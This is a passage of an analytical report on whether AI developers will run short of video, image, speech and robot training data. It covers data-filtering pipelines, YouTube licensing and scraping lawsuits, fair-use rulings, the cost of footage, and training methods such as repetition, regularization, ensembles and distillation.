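The gap narrows in mixture-of-experts models, where the data exponents are 0.59 for text and 0.64 for images. At 1 trillion active parameters, the relative need is about 10 times the baseline instead of 51. This helps reconcile the two media in one model, as Tong and colleagues say, but it doesn't relieve a shortage of images. The need for text grows faster than before, and the exponent for images also rises slightly.

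### More images often add little

Wang and colleagues' experiment points the other way. They trained models to match images with the text that accompanies them on the web, using 1 billion, 10 billion or 100 billion distinct pairs. Every model saw 100 billion examples in total, so it made a hundred passes over the smallest dataset, ten over the middle one and a single pass over the largest. These are some of the error rates for the biggest model, in percent:

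| Test | 1 billion pairs | 10 billion | 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the object in a photograph (ImageNet) | 29.6 | 25.6 | 24.9 |
| Classifying tiny pictures (CIFAR-100) | 23.5 | 19.8 | 21.4 |
| Finding the caption for an image (COCO) | 48.6 | 42.0 | 42.5 |
| Guessing where a household photograph was taken (Dollar Street) | 64.6 | 59.1 | 53.7 |

Going from 1 billion to 10 billion pairs helped on all four. A further increase to 100 billion made no reliable difference on the standard tests, which mostly show things that are common in Western countries, but it did help with household scenes from around the world and with rare languages such as Telugu, which makes up less than 0.04 percent of the web. The rarest language that Wang and colleagues tracked was about 0.001 percent of their data. That is about 100,000 pairs in a dataset of 10 billion and a million in one of 100 billion,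 which would explain why the larger dataset helps with rare languages.

Because total training was equal, the experiment also tested the effect of repeating data. For common subjects, ten passes over 10 billion images worked about as well as one pass over 100 billion, so a developer who runs out of new pictures of dogs, for example, may lose very little.

Results for video are similar. Assran and colleagues increased their dataset from 2 million to 22 million videos and gained an average of 1.0 percentage point across six classification tests. Making the model about three times larger added 1.5 points. Choosing better scenes from one large YouTube collection, instead of training on all of it, added 1.4 points, more than the elevenfold increase in data. The larger models benefited more from the full dataset.

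Meta's researchers saw even bigger effects from selection in DINOv3. They grouped their Instagram images by similarity and drew a balanced sample from the groups so that common subjects would not crowd out rare ones. They then added images similar to those in established research datasets. In short training runs, a model trained on the final mixture scored 87.0 percent on a test of identifying plants and animals, compared with 70.1 percent for one trained on the raw pool. On ImageNet, which has more familiar categories, the gain was only 2.4 points.

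These results conflict with the scaling law less than they appear to. Tong and colleagues measured how well a model generates images, which requires far more detail than naming what is in them. They also found that larger models need more training tokens, whereas Wang and colleagues held total training fixed and used fairly small models. Some of the extra tokens can come from repeated passes over the same data. It is not yet known how many passes a very large video generator can make before it stops improving, and the answer strongly affects when a shortage would begin.

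### Why developers discard most footage

The usable supply is smaller than the total. NVIDIA reports that, to prepare training data for Cosmos-Predict2.5, its software first splits each video wherever the camera shot changes, because a clip that jumps between scenes would teach a model that one place can suddenly become another. The software then discards pieces shorter than 5 seconds, which leaves over 6 billion clips of 5 to 60 seconds.

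A series of filters then removes clips that look bad, have unsuitable motion, contain too much added text, are distorted or have other faults, such as a video playing inside another video. The last filter is a vision-language model, which runs last because it needs the most compute. NVIDIA also excludes video games and cartoons, which don't obey real physics, and removes clips that closely resemble others. About 200 million clips remain.

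The share that survives varies widely. *VidaForge* (2026), which describes open tools for preparing video data, has one of the more lenient examples.

| Pipeline | Before | After | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Predict2.5, video | over 6 billion clips | 200 million | about 4% |
| Cosmos 3, images | 7.8 billion | 767 million | 10% |
| DINOv3, images | about 17 billion | 1.7 billion | 10% |
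| VidaForge, video | 716,000 clips | 352,000 | 49% |

VidaForge's high figure is probably due in part to its starting material, a collection that other researchers had already prepared for training.

NVIDIA reports that the first Cosmos pipeline kept 30 percent of its clips. The later fall to 4 percent was smaller when measured in hours. The first model's roughly 100 million clips were each at most a minute long, so they totaled at most about 1.7 million hours, or 8 percent of the raw footage.

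Keeping 4 percent of YouTube would leave about 98 million of its 2.45 billion hours, or 90 trillion tokens at Tong and colleagues' rate. With the same illustrative starting point as before, a dense model of about 140 billion parameters would use all of it. Training that model would take less than 10²⁶ FLOP, not much more than Behemoth took. This is about as strong a case for an early shortage of video as the evidence supports. It leaves out other platforms, still images and repeated passes over the data, all of which would delay the shortage.

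Also, footage that strict filters reject may still be useful. When raw video is plentiful, losing a good clip matters little, and NVIDIA became stricter as its collection grew. For the pretraining of Cosmos 3, it kept clips with motion blur, compression noise or added text. Which clips are useful depends on the model's purpose. The Emu3.5 pipeline removes videos of people simply talking to the camera, which a speech model needs, and a cartoon generator would need the cartoons that NVIDIA throws away.

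*Visko Orbis 1.0* (2026), which describes a live video generator, warns that aggressive filtering can leave a clean but narrow dataset dominated by static scenes and polished footage. Wang and colleagues found something similar for images. Their quality filter left 5 billion pairs of images and English text, and filtering of this kind removed a disproportionate share of material from other cultures.

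AI-generated uploads are harder to assess. Omdia names them as one cause of YouTube's recent growth, but Advanced Television's report doesn't give their share. A generated clip in which a cup passes through a table would teach a video model the wrong physics. Generated material can still be useful when a developer chooses it carefully. For example, synthetic pictures make up 36 percent of the images in Cosmos 3's second training stage. But a developer using uploads first has to find out which ones are generated.

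Most footage also lacks an accurate description, which a model needs to generate video from a written request. Another model can write these descriptions with fairly little computing. For the first Cosmos model, NVIDIA had a vision-language model write about 97 words on each clip, and one H100 processor could describe nearly two clips a second. At that speed, 100 processors would finish 100 million clips in six days.

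### Recordings that are already scarce

Speech in less-recorded languages is one clear shortage. The first Whisper model was trained on 680,000 hours of audio, but only 117,000 of those were transcribed speech in languages other than English. They were spread over 96 languages, an average of about 1,200 hours each, and most languages had fewer than 1,000. Radford and colleagues found that each halving of the error rate takes 16 times as much audio, so a language with 1,000 hours would need 16,000 to halve its errors and 256,000 to halve them again.

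Larger collections help these languages less than their size suggests. About 80 percent of the 20 million hours used to train Qwen3-Omni's audio encoder is Chinese and English speech. Speech recognition data for all other languages makes up about 10 percent, or 2 million hours. Wang and colleagues improved results for seven rare languages by raising each to 1 percent of the training mixture, with little harm to the common ones. They used images with text, so this is only indirect evidence for speech. Training on the same recordings more often also can't supply words or accents that nobody recorded.

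Useful recordings of natural two-way conversation are scarce because podcasts and films usually mix the voices together, and much of the talk is edited or performed. A model that talks with people has to learn when to wait, when to interrupt and how to murmur agreement while someone else is speaking. Ideally it would learn this from recordings with each voice on a separate track. Fisher, a well-known research collection of English telephone calls recorded that way, has only about 2,000 hours. Matching voices to faces is also difficult. NVIDIA found usable sound in 138.9 million of its Cosmos 3 clips but selected only 6 million in which the speech matched a visible speaker.

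People produce an enormous amount of conversation, but conversations that are both recorded and available to developers are in short supply. In 2022, Villalobos and colleagues assumed that each person speaks or writes 5,000 to 20,000 words a day, and that 0.5 to 50 percent of those words pass through a digital device. Their median estimate for the accumulated total was 1.5 × 10¹⁷ words, over 6,000 times what YouTube would contain if every video had someone talking throughout. They put little trust in this estimate, and most of those words are in private calls and messages that nobody kept or that developers can't use.

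Long, coherent video is also scarce. YouTube has plenty of long videos, but editors cut them into short shots. NVIDIA's 35 million hours divided by 6 billion clips comes to about 21 seconds per clip, although its pipeline allowed up to a minute. *Summer-22B* (2026) describes a video model trained on clips of 3 to 30 seconds, and the video generator in *Conditional Residual Prediction* (2026) learned from about 15 million clips of 5 to 6 seconds. Training on such short clips gives a model no examples of a character leaving a room and coming back ten minutes later.

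The computation needed to process video is part of the explanation, so more long footage alone would not solve the problem. Emu3.5's developers kept scenes in order, together with what people said in them, but the model can take in at most 32,768 tokens at once. That is 32 frames at 1,024 tokens each, or about two minutes of video at its average sampling rate.

The most severe shortage is of video paired with actions. Ordinary footage shows what happened, but a robot has to know what would happen if it moved its arm left instead of right. For this, each recording needs a record of the movements or commands that produced it. NVIDIA gathered 61,300 hours of such material for Cosmos 3:

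| Kind of recording | Hours |
|---|---|
| People's hands at work, filmed from a camera on the head | 41,300 |
| Driving | 10,000 |
| Robots | 5,400 |
| Camera movements, estimated from ordinary video | 4,600 |

The robot recordings amount to about 0.0002 percent of YouTube's hours, and more than 80 percent of them come from one source, AgiBot. Software can infer a camera's movement from video alone, which is how NVIDIA obtained the data in the last row. The forces and commands inside a robot arm are much harder to recover from footage.

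However, a small amount of this data can be enough for simple tasks. After training V-JEPA 2 on ordinary video, Assran and colleagues added less than 62 hours of robot recordings. The resulting model could control robot arms in two laboratories that were not in its training data, picking up unfamiliar objects and moving them to a place shown in a picture. The tests used only one type of arm, and a robot that cooks or repairs machinery would presumably need far more data.

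## How much of the material can developers obtain, and can they record more?

Robot recordings are scarce because hardly anyone makes them. Ordinary video is plentiful, but most of it belongs to the people who made it and is hosted on platforms that forbid outsiders to copy it. Developers have copied a lot of it anyway, and American courts are now deciding whether that is legal.

### What YouTube allows

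YouTube's *Terms of Service* (2023) allow people to watch videos for personal, non-commercial use. People may not download or copy videos unless YouTube offers that option or gives written permission, and the rights holders may also have to agree. YouTube also bans robots and scrapers, except for public search engines that follow its robots.txt, a file that lists the pages crawlers should not visit.

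Creators keep ownership of their videos, and the licence they give YouTube isn't exclusive. A creator can therefore sell the original files directly to an AI company that has no right to take the same videos from the site.

YouTube also has a setting that lets outside companies train on a creator's videos. According to YouTube's *Your content & third-party training*, it is off by default. A creator who turns it on can pick companies from a list or allow all of them. YouTube may then share the videos only if every other rights holder has also agreed. For example, a travel video with a pop song in the background could need the record label's consent. According to YouTube's *Allow third-party training*, labels and studios that use Content ID, YouTube's system for finding copyrighted material in uploads, make a single choice for all the videos they have claimed.

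YouTube arranges no payment, so creators have little reason to turn the setting on. Nobody seems to have published how many have done so. The number would be easy to estimate, because Google's *Video trainability* describes a public interface that gives the status of any video, and the Amherst researchers already collect random samples of videos.

The Decoder's *YouTube's new controls let creators decide if AI can train* lists 17 companies that creators could allow to train on their videos. Creators have sued seven of them (Amazon, Apple, ByteDance, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Runway) for allegedly taking videos without asking.

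### What Google can do with the same videos

Google owns YouTube, so it doesn't need to scrape it. Everyone who uploads a video gives YouTube a free, worldwide licence to copy it and make new works from it. The licence covers use in the business of YouTube and its affiliates, the other companies in Google's parent group, Alphabet. It lasts for a "commercially reasonable" time after the creator deletes the video, and YouTube may keep a copy on its servers.

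In its September 2024 post *Our commitment to responsible AI development*, YouTube confirms that it uses uploads for machine learning and AI across YouTube and Google. It gives modest examples, such as recommendations and automatic dubbing, and promises to keep blocking outsiders who scrape the site. But according to TheWrap's *YouTube Videos Are Being Used to Train Google’s AI ‘Responsibly’*, Google also uses uploads to train Gemini, its main family of models, and the video generator Veo 3, and creators can't opt out.

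The European Commission opened an antitrust investigation into this arrangement in December 2025. The Commission, as quoted by the German broadcaster DW, complains that Google requires creators to grant it the data when they upload and doesn't pay them for it, while YouTube's policies bar rival developers from training on the same videos. If proven, this may be an abuse of a dominant position, according to the Commission's announcement on the Dutch site 1848. Google replied that the complaint "risks stifling innovation", according to Fortune's *Google illegally scraped the web to fix its AI problems* (2025). The Commission doesn't seem to have announced an outcome.

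YouTube has about 70 times as many hours of video as NVIDIA collected for Cosmos-Predict2.5. Access to it seems to give Google only a small advantage in language models, since neither the speech nor the pictures would add much. The advantage is larger for video generators and simulators, but even there it may not put Google very far ahead at present, because Meta gained little from a much larger video dataset for V-JEPA 2. The advantage should grow as models get larger, and Google would be the last developer to run short of video.

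The licence also doesn't cover the many film clips and songs on YouTube that the uploader doesn't own, because an uploader can't license somebody else's work. For those, Google needs either the owner's permission or the same legal defence as everyone else.

### The lawsuits over downloading

The creators' suits mostly come from one group. Ted Entertainment, which runs the h3h3 channels, and two golf channels have sued Meta, Nvidia, ByteDance, Snap, Apple and Amazon, according to Tubefilter. Law360's *YouTube Creators Say Amazon, OpenAI, Apple Scrape For AI* adds OpenAI to the list and reports the allegation that the companies ran automated download programs on machines that kept changing their IP addresses so that YouTube wouldn't notice.

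These cases rely on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 US law that forbids bypassing a technical barrier that controls access to a copyrighted work. Bypassing such a barrier is a separate offence from copyright infringement, so a company might lose even if training on the videos is legal.

The main dispute is whether YouTube has such a barrier. This part of the DMCA prohibits defeating controls on access, but not controls on copying. Nvidia argues that the creators have described no access control, as Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *NVIDIA moves to dismiss YouTube creator Ted Entertainment’s complaint* (2026) reports. The argument is reasonable because anyone can watch most YouTube videos without a password.

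But in early 2026 a judge let a similar claim go ahead in a case about reaction videos rather than AI. She accepted that YouTube's "rolling-cipher technology", which is meant to stop unauthorized downloads, could count as an access control, according to Copyhype's *Friday's Endnotes* (2026). However, *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling* (Sookman, 2025) reports that the court in that case held that robots.txt files are only requests for crawlers to stay away, so OpenAI did not bypass an access control by ignoring them.

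Most of the rulings on YouTube scraping in 2026 have gone the creators' way:

| Defendant | Where the case stands |
|---|---|
| Snap | A judge let the claims proceed in August 2026 |
| Apple | A judge let the claims proceed in October 2026 |
| ByteDance | A judge found it plausible that the company had bypassed some of YouTube's protections |
| Runway | A New York judge refused to dismiss the case |
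| Nvidia | At a July 2026 hearing, the judge doubted that it was a copyright dispute |

MediaPost reports the rulings on Snap (*Judge Sides Against Snap In Scraping Battle*, 2026) and Apple (*Apple Must Face Suit Over YouTube Scraping*, 2026), and Law360 reports those on ByteDance (*ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit*) and Runway (*Runway AI Must Face Video Scraping DMCA Suit, Judge Says*). At this stage a judge assumes that the accusations are true and decides only whether the alleged conduct would break the law, so no court has yet found that any of these companies scraped YouTube illegally. Judges in the other cases could still come to share the Nvidia judge's doubts, which Miller describes in *US judge questions if Nvidia AI training lawsuit is copyright dispute* (2026).

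The DMCA sets damages of $200 to $2,500 for each violation. A million hours of YouTube is about 11.8 million videos, at an average of 305 seconds each. If each download counted as one violation and every owner won, a developer would owe at least $2.4 billion. That is an extreme case, but it helps explain why the suits matter even to companies that can easily afford lawyers.

### Whether training is fair use

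In the United States, whether a developer may train on copyrighted work without permission depends largely on fair use, which allows some copying. Courts consider the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the market for the original. No major ruling yet concerns a model trained on video, so the closest guidance comes from three cases about text.

| Case | What the court decided | What it left open |
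|---|---|---|
| Bartz v. Anthropic (2025) | Training a language model on books was fair use, but keeping a general library of pirated books was not | The parties settled, so no appeals court will review it |
| Kadrey v. Meta (2025) | Meta won because the authors offered too little evidence | The judge thought that training on copyrighted books would usually be illegal |
| Thomson Reuters v. Ross (2026) | Ross could not copy a competitor's legal summaries to train a rival product | How far this applies to general-purpose models |

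The first two entries follow the law professor Jorge Contreras's summary in *AI Copyright* (2026). The outcome in Bartz depended on how Anthropic got the books. The judge had no objection to print copies that the company bought and scanned. A court approved a $1.5 billion settlement over the pirated copies in July 2026, according to Mills (2026), *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*. That is roughly $3,000 for each of about half a million books.

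If courts treat a forbidden download from YouTube like a pirated book, a developer could convince a court that training on the videos was legal and still owe a lot of money for how it got them. The two cases differ somewhat, though, because YouTube shows its videos legally to anyone, while the pirate libraries had no right to distribute the books.

The Ross decision, from 29 September 2026, is the first of the three from an appeals court. Ross had trained its own legal search tool on headnotes, the short summaries of legal points in Thomson Reuters's Westlaw database. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case" because the headnotes were original enough for protection and Ross wanted to compete directly, using them for a very similar purpose.

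People disagree about how far this ruling reaches. Mills reads it as a rule that training isn't fair use wherever a licensing market exists or is emerging. That would badly hurt the case of anyone who scraped footage, since people now sell footage for training. The judge's own summary is narrower. *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026), published by the rights holders' group Copyright Alliance, takes the view stated in its title. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court was wrong about merger, the rule that copyright can't protect an expression when there are only a few ways to express the idea. That objection matters for one-sentence summaries of a legal rule but hardly matters for video.

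I'd expect—and the logic of the ruling supports this—video and music generators to have a harder time than chatbots.

A generated song or stock clip can replace the recordings the model learned from, much as Ross's tool was meant to replace Westlaw. A chatbot that learned to converse from transcripts of cooking videos competes less directly with the cooks. Ross's tool only found existing court opinions and wrote nothing new, so a developer of a generative model can still argue that its use is more transformative.

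Judges increasingly agree that training a general-purpose model is highly transformative, which favours fair use, according to Morrison Foerster's *AI trends for 2026 copyright litigation* (2026). The law firm saw sharp disagreement on the other issues and expected no final answers in 2026. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI cos in United States* (2026) counted 138 suits at the end of August, including Disney's cases against the image and video generators Midjourney and MiniMax.

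### Music

The first ruling on recordings may come in music. Universal, Sony and Warner sued the song generators Suno and Udio in June 2024. Universal settled with Udio in October 2025 and licensed its catalogue for a new service, though reportedly only the music of artists who opt in (Copyright Alliance, *AI Copyright Lawsuit Developments in 2025*). Warner settled with both companies a month later. Suno agreed to release new models based on licensed music and phase out its old ones, according to Copyright Alliance's *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2025*. *Suno Is Now (Legally) Training AI on Licensed Music* (Boisvert, 2026) reports that Suno was training on licensed music by September 2026.

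Universal and Sony are still suing Suno, and in September 2026 they filed a second suit over 60,202 more recordings, according to PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026). US law allows $750 to $150,000 for each infringed work, so the suit could cost Suno from $45 million to $9 billion. The labels also argue that Suno found an indirect way to train its newest models on unlicensed music (Campbell, *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright*, 2026). Sony has filed a second suit of its own in New York over thousands of recordings, according to Law360's *Sony Lobs Another Copyright Suit Against AI Music Generator*.

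In its October answer to the labels' second suit, Suno admitted taking training audio from YouTube with a common download program and pleaded fair use, according to PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (2026). This makes the case a clearer test of fair use than the creators' suits, where the companies may still dispute the facts. PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026) reports that at the end of October the judge had not yet ruled on fair use in the first case, and Suno asked to pause the second until that ruling.

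A licence from a label doesn't resolve who gets the money, either. Tech Times' *Musicians Sue Warner and Universal Over AI Settlement Money* (2026) reports that the American Federation of Musicians has sued Warner and Universal over their AI settlements.

### Rules outside the United States

Other countries mostly have specific exceptions for computer analysis instead of a general fair-use test. The European Union's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining, unless the rights holder has opted out. Research organisations may copy works for scientific research even if the rights holder has opted out. Japan's 2018 law is more permissive and allows copying for data analysis, even commercially, as long as this doesn't unreasonably harm the copyright owner. Britain's 2014 exception covers only non-commercial research.

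These exceptions don't protect everything a developer does. *Humans 1, AI 0* (Green, 2026) reports that GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany, won a case against Suno in 2026. Training in a country with more permissive copyright law may not help much if the company still wants to sell the model in Europe.

### What footage costs

Developers can avoid all this by paying for material. Sellers include stock libraries such as Shutterstock, specialist data brokers, and creators with unused footage. Bloomberg reported in January 2025 that AI companies were paying creators $1 to $4 a minute for unpublished video, with higher prices for material such as drone footage. Reuters reported in April 2024 that buyers would pay $1 to $2 per image and $100 to $300 per hour of longer film. These prices are old, but they give a sense of scale.

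At Bloomberg's prices, a million hours (60 million minutes) of licensed video would cost $60 million to $240 million. Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model on 16,000 H100 processors for 72 days, according to Epoch AI. That is about 28 million processor-hours, which would cost $55 million to $83 million at a rental price of $2 to $3 an hour. The video would therefore have cost about as much as that training run, and possibly several times more. The 35 million hours behind Cosmos-Predict2.5 would cost at least $2.1 billion, and all of YouTube at least $147 billion.

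Buying video for the words spoken in it makes no sense at these prices. A trillion tokens of speech would cost at least $5 billion, while extracting about 250 billion tokens of text from Harvard's scanned books would cost about $75,000.

Large buyers pay much less per item. Reuters reported that Shutterstock's first deals with big technology companies were worth $25 million to $50 million each and gave access to hundreds of millions of images, videos and music files. If a deal covered 300 million files, each file cost 8 to 17 cents. But a stock library has a limited amount of polished footage, and a buyer who needs tens of millions of hours has to negotiate with a very large number of small owners.

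The market for creators' footage was also tiny when Bloomberg wrote about Troveo, one of the brokers. Troveo had by then paid creators a little over $5 million. At $1 to $4 a minute, that bought about 21,000 to 83,000 hours, less than 0.004 percent of the video on YouTube.

### Has copyright reduced the supply?

In 2024, Epoch AI expected that copyright would not much reduce the total volume of training data. So far that has mostly held. Developers' documented collections kept growing as the number of lawsuits rose, and the main settlements led to payments and licences. Courts have also been fairly sympathetic to training itself, at least for language models.

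However, developers do not have equal access to this material. Google has a licence for most of YouTube, and a rich company can risk a lawsuit or buy footage, but a small company or a university may be able to do neither. The forecast also depends on courts continuing to tolerate unlicensed training. If the creators win their DMCA claims and the labels win against Suno, an American developer without its own platform could go from billions of hours of video to the far smaller amount it can license. Epoch AI's view was fair for text in 2024, but I would trust it less for video.

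### Recording new material

Cameras could produce far more than anyone has uploaded. Epoch AI illustrates this with the 7 billion image sensors that manufacturers made in 2020. If all of them recorded continuously, they would capture

7 billion × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 2 × 10¹⁷ seconds a year

That is about 23,000 times the length of everything on YouTube. But most of these sensors are in phones, which are in pockets or face down on tables for most of the day, and a security camera in an empty corridor records almost the same picture all night. At 1 GB an hour, a year of this footage would fill 56 trillion gigabytes. Even at one cent per gigabyte, the disks would cost over $500 billion, not including the cost of finding the useful parts and getting permission from the people in them.

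Paying people to record the material a model lacks is more practical. For first-person video, a worker wears a small head-mounted camera while cooking, cleaning or assembling parts, and the footage shows a robot what the hands do. Ego4D, an academic project, collected about 3,700 hours this way from more than 900 people in nine countries.

The cost of recording new video depends mainly on wages. If a developer paid $15 per recorded hour, a million hours would cost $15 million, a quarter of the lowest price for licensing the same amount of video. About 670 people could record that much in a year if each recorded 1,500 hours. At the same rates, matching the total length of YouTube's videos in a year would take 1.6 million people and cost $37 billion. It would also produce a lot of nearly identical footage, because someone who packs boxes all day does much the same thing in the thousandth hour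 as in the first.

Robot demonstrations are slower to collect. An operator usually guides the arm by remote control while the system records video and every movement. For DROID, a dataset published in 2024, 50 people at 13 institutions spent a year collecting 350 hours. A company with many robots can collect data much faster than a group of university laboratories, but it still needs a robot and normally an operator for every hour it records. Simulated video could supply some of the data that developers don't record with robots.

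Developers can collect new video more cheaply from cameras that customers have already bought. Tesla trains its driving software on video from customers' cars, and Meta may train on pictures that people ask its smart glasses to analyse. This gives companies that sell the devices an advantage, much as owning YouTube does for Google. Driving footage is plentiful but covers a narrow range of scenes, and glasses record only when the wearer wants them to.

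### Privacy and consent

Private calls and meetings would supply the natural conversation that speech models lack. But in some US states, including California, everyone on a call has to agree to be recorded. After an outcry from users in 2023 over new terms that seemed to allow AI training on calls, the video-call company Zoom promised not to train on customers' audio or video without consent.

Some people will sell recordings of their conversations. Neon, an app that became popular in September 2025, paid users 30 cents a minute to record their phone calls and sold the recordings to AI companies. That is $18 an hour for each user, less than most creators were getting for video. To avoid recording people without their consent, Neon said it recorded only the user's side of a call unless both callers had the app. One-sided recordings lack the back-and-forth that makes conversation valuable.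 Within days, TechCrunch found that users could access other people's recordings and transcripts, and the founder took the app offline.

European data protection law covers even published recordings of identifiable people, and the person who uploads a street scene can't consent for everyone in it. Developers can blur faces, but a model needs visible faces to learn expressions or match voices to lips. Privacy therefore most limits the supply of recordings of conversation and home life, which are already scarce, and least limits that of landscapes, machinery and film.

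### Spending on data

In an essay, willdepue estimates, without giving a source, that AI developers pay outside suppliers about $7 billion a year for new data, not counting their own collection work. The essay predicts more than $100 billion a year by 2030, which would require spending to almost double every year. It also calls a rise of more than tenfold by 2030 "quite reasonable", but that could mean little more than $70 billion a year.

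At $1 to $4 a minute, $7 billion would buy 29 to 117 million hours of video, or about 1 to 5 percent of YouTube. A budget of $100 billion would buy 17 to 68 percent, if that much were for sale and the price stayed the same. Neither condition is likely to hold, because a buyer that large would push prices up.

Most of the money spent on data does not go to footage. According to an essay by willdepue, demand is shifting towards difficult tasks and specialist work that experts create for AI agents. Mercor, a company that supplies such experts, is rumoured to have revenue of $2 billion, more than a quarter of the estimated total. The essay suggests buying private datasets, or even whole companies for their data, and asking important firms to stop deleting their records. One reader commented on the essay that firms with valuable data have good reason to refuse, since an AI developer that learns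 how they work could sell that knowledge to their competitors.

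## Can better training methods make up for scarce data?

A developer that can't get more data can try training methods that make better use of the data it has. In small experiments with text, researchers have matched the results of ordinary training with between a fifth and three quarters of the data. If these savings held for the largest models, even the smallest saving would help a language model more than transcribing all of YouTube, which would add at most 6 percent to the text on the indexed web.

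### What another pass is worth

The simplest method is to train on the same data again. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters to find out how much each further pass over the data adds. They fitted this formula to the results:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of distinct tokens, and R is the number of repeats after the first pass. D′ replaces D in the scaling law and is the effective amount of data, meaning the number of fresh tokens that would have been equally useful. The constant R*, fitted at 15.39, determines how quickly repeated data loses its value.

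Four passes mean three repeats, so

D′ = U × (1 + 15.39 × (1 − e^(−3/15.39))) = 3.73 U

By the same calculation, 16 passes give 10.58 U. Four passes are worth 93 percent as much as the same number of fresh tokens, and 16 passes are worth 66 percent as much. D′ cannot exceed 16.39 U, no matter how many passes are used.

Training on the same data a few times can work almost as well as training on new data. In one direct comparison, an 8.7-billion-parameter model trained four times on 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5 percent higher than the same model trained once on 178 billion tokens. Epoch AI's estimate of 300 trillion usable tokens already includes the benefit of repetition, so counting it again would overstate the supply.

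Muennighoff and colleagues also tried replacing some of the text with Python code. Code could fill half of an 84-billion-token dataset before scores on language tests began to fall. Code is therefore a better substitute for ordinary text than images are. In Meta's August study, images lowered language scores when they made up half the data.

The formula's main weakness is that it allows extra passes over the data to become worthless but never harmful. In practice, a model trained on the same text too many times starts to memorize it and gets worse at predicting new text, which is called overfitting. Muennighoff and colleagues saw overfitting in some of their runs and excluded those they could identify from the fit.

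Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, correct this by adding a penalty to the loss. In its simplest form the penalty is

P × R × N/U

where N is the number of parameters and P is a fitted constant. It grows with the number of repeats and with the size of the model relative to its data. To test the correction, they trained the model that each formula recommended for the same compute budget and 500 million distinct tokens. The 2023 formula recommended seven passes, which gave a perplexity of 19.3. The new one recommended three passes with a larger model and reached 17.7.

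*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) measured the value of repeated text more directly, by comparing each run with runs on fresh text. On a second pass, a token was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 fresh tokens. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of fresh ones after four or five passes in models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes in models trained on 300 tokens per parameter. The 2023 formula puts that point at about 26 passes.

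About a quarter of the repeated runs that could be compared this way ended with a higher loss than a single pass over the same text. Almost all of these were extreme cases, with many passes and little distinct data per parameter. Reading one part of the dataset several times in a row before moving on to the next did much more harm than spreading the repeats across the whole run.

The newer measurements suggest that repeating data helps less than the 2023 formula predicts, but they don't contradict the advice to make a few passes. They come from small models, with at most 361 million parameters in the main experiment. With the amount of distinct text held fixed, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. However, developers of commercial models usually train on many tokens per parameter, which makes repetition safer.

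### Training several models on the same text

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how to get the best possible model from a fixed amount of data with unlimited compute. Most of their experiments used 200 million tokens of web text. Ordinary training gave a loss of 3.75, even with the best model size and number of passes over the data.

Their first improvement was stronger regularization, which discourages memorizing. They used weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step, so a parameter stays large only if training on the data keeps increasing it. The usual setting is 0.1, but the best setting for models with 600 million parameters or more was 3.2, about 30 times as strong. With weight decay tuned, larger models kept improving where they had previously begun to overfit. Extrapolating the trend to a model of unlimited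 size gives a loss of 3.43.

They then trained ensembles, groups of models that learn from the same data but start from different random parameters and read the data in a different order. An ensemble predicts the next token by averaging its members' scores for each candidate. Because each member learns somewhat different patterns, some of their errors cancel out. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models did better than the predicted limit for a single model of any size. The best ensembles used slightly overfitted members, trained with about twice as many passes over the data and half the weight decay that worked best for a single model.

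An ensemble of eight models takes eight times as much computation to run as one of its members. To avoid this, Kim and colleagues used distillation, in which a new model learns from the output of an existing one. The ensemble generated text without a prompt, and a new model with 300 million parameters trained on a mixture of that text and the original 200 million tokens. The new model kept 83 percent of the ensemble's advantage over the best ordinary model of the same size.

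| Training method, all on 200 million tokens | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training, best model size | 3.75 |
| One model with 300 million parameters, strong weight decay | 3.57 |
| One model of unlimited size, strong weight decay (extrapolated) | 3.43 |
| One model with 300 million parameters, distilled from the ensemble | 3.36 |
| Eight models with 300 million parameters each | 3.32 |
| Unlimited number of models of unlimited size (extrapolated) | 3.17 |

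Ordinary training would need 5.17 times as much data to reach the loss in the last row. That is the paper's main figure for the data saving, but it describes a model that nobody can build. The best ensemble in the paper's experiments had five models with 1.4 billion parameters each and cut the data needed by a factor of 3.75. A single model of that size cut it by a factor of 2.09, so much of the practical gain came from better settings.

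The full method needs an enormous amount of compute. For 200 million tokens, the compute-optimal rule calls for a model with 10 million parameters and about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Training five models of 1.4 billion parameters each for 16 passes over the data takes about 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly 11,000 times as much. For the effective stock of 300 trillion tokens, the rule already calls for about 500 times the compute used to train Llama 4 Behemoth, so multiplying that by thousands is not feasible for now. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) distinguishes training runs limited by compute from those limited by data or by model size, and ensembles help only when compute is plentiful. Stronger weight decay, by contrast, adds almost no compute to a training run.

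It is also unclear whether the saving would be the same for much larger datasets. Kim and colleagues repeated the experiments with up to 1.6 billion tokens and found that the saving hardly changed, but 300 trillion tokens is almost 190,000 times as many.

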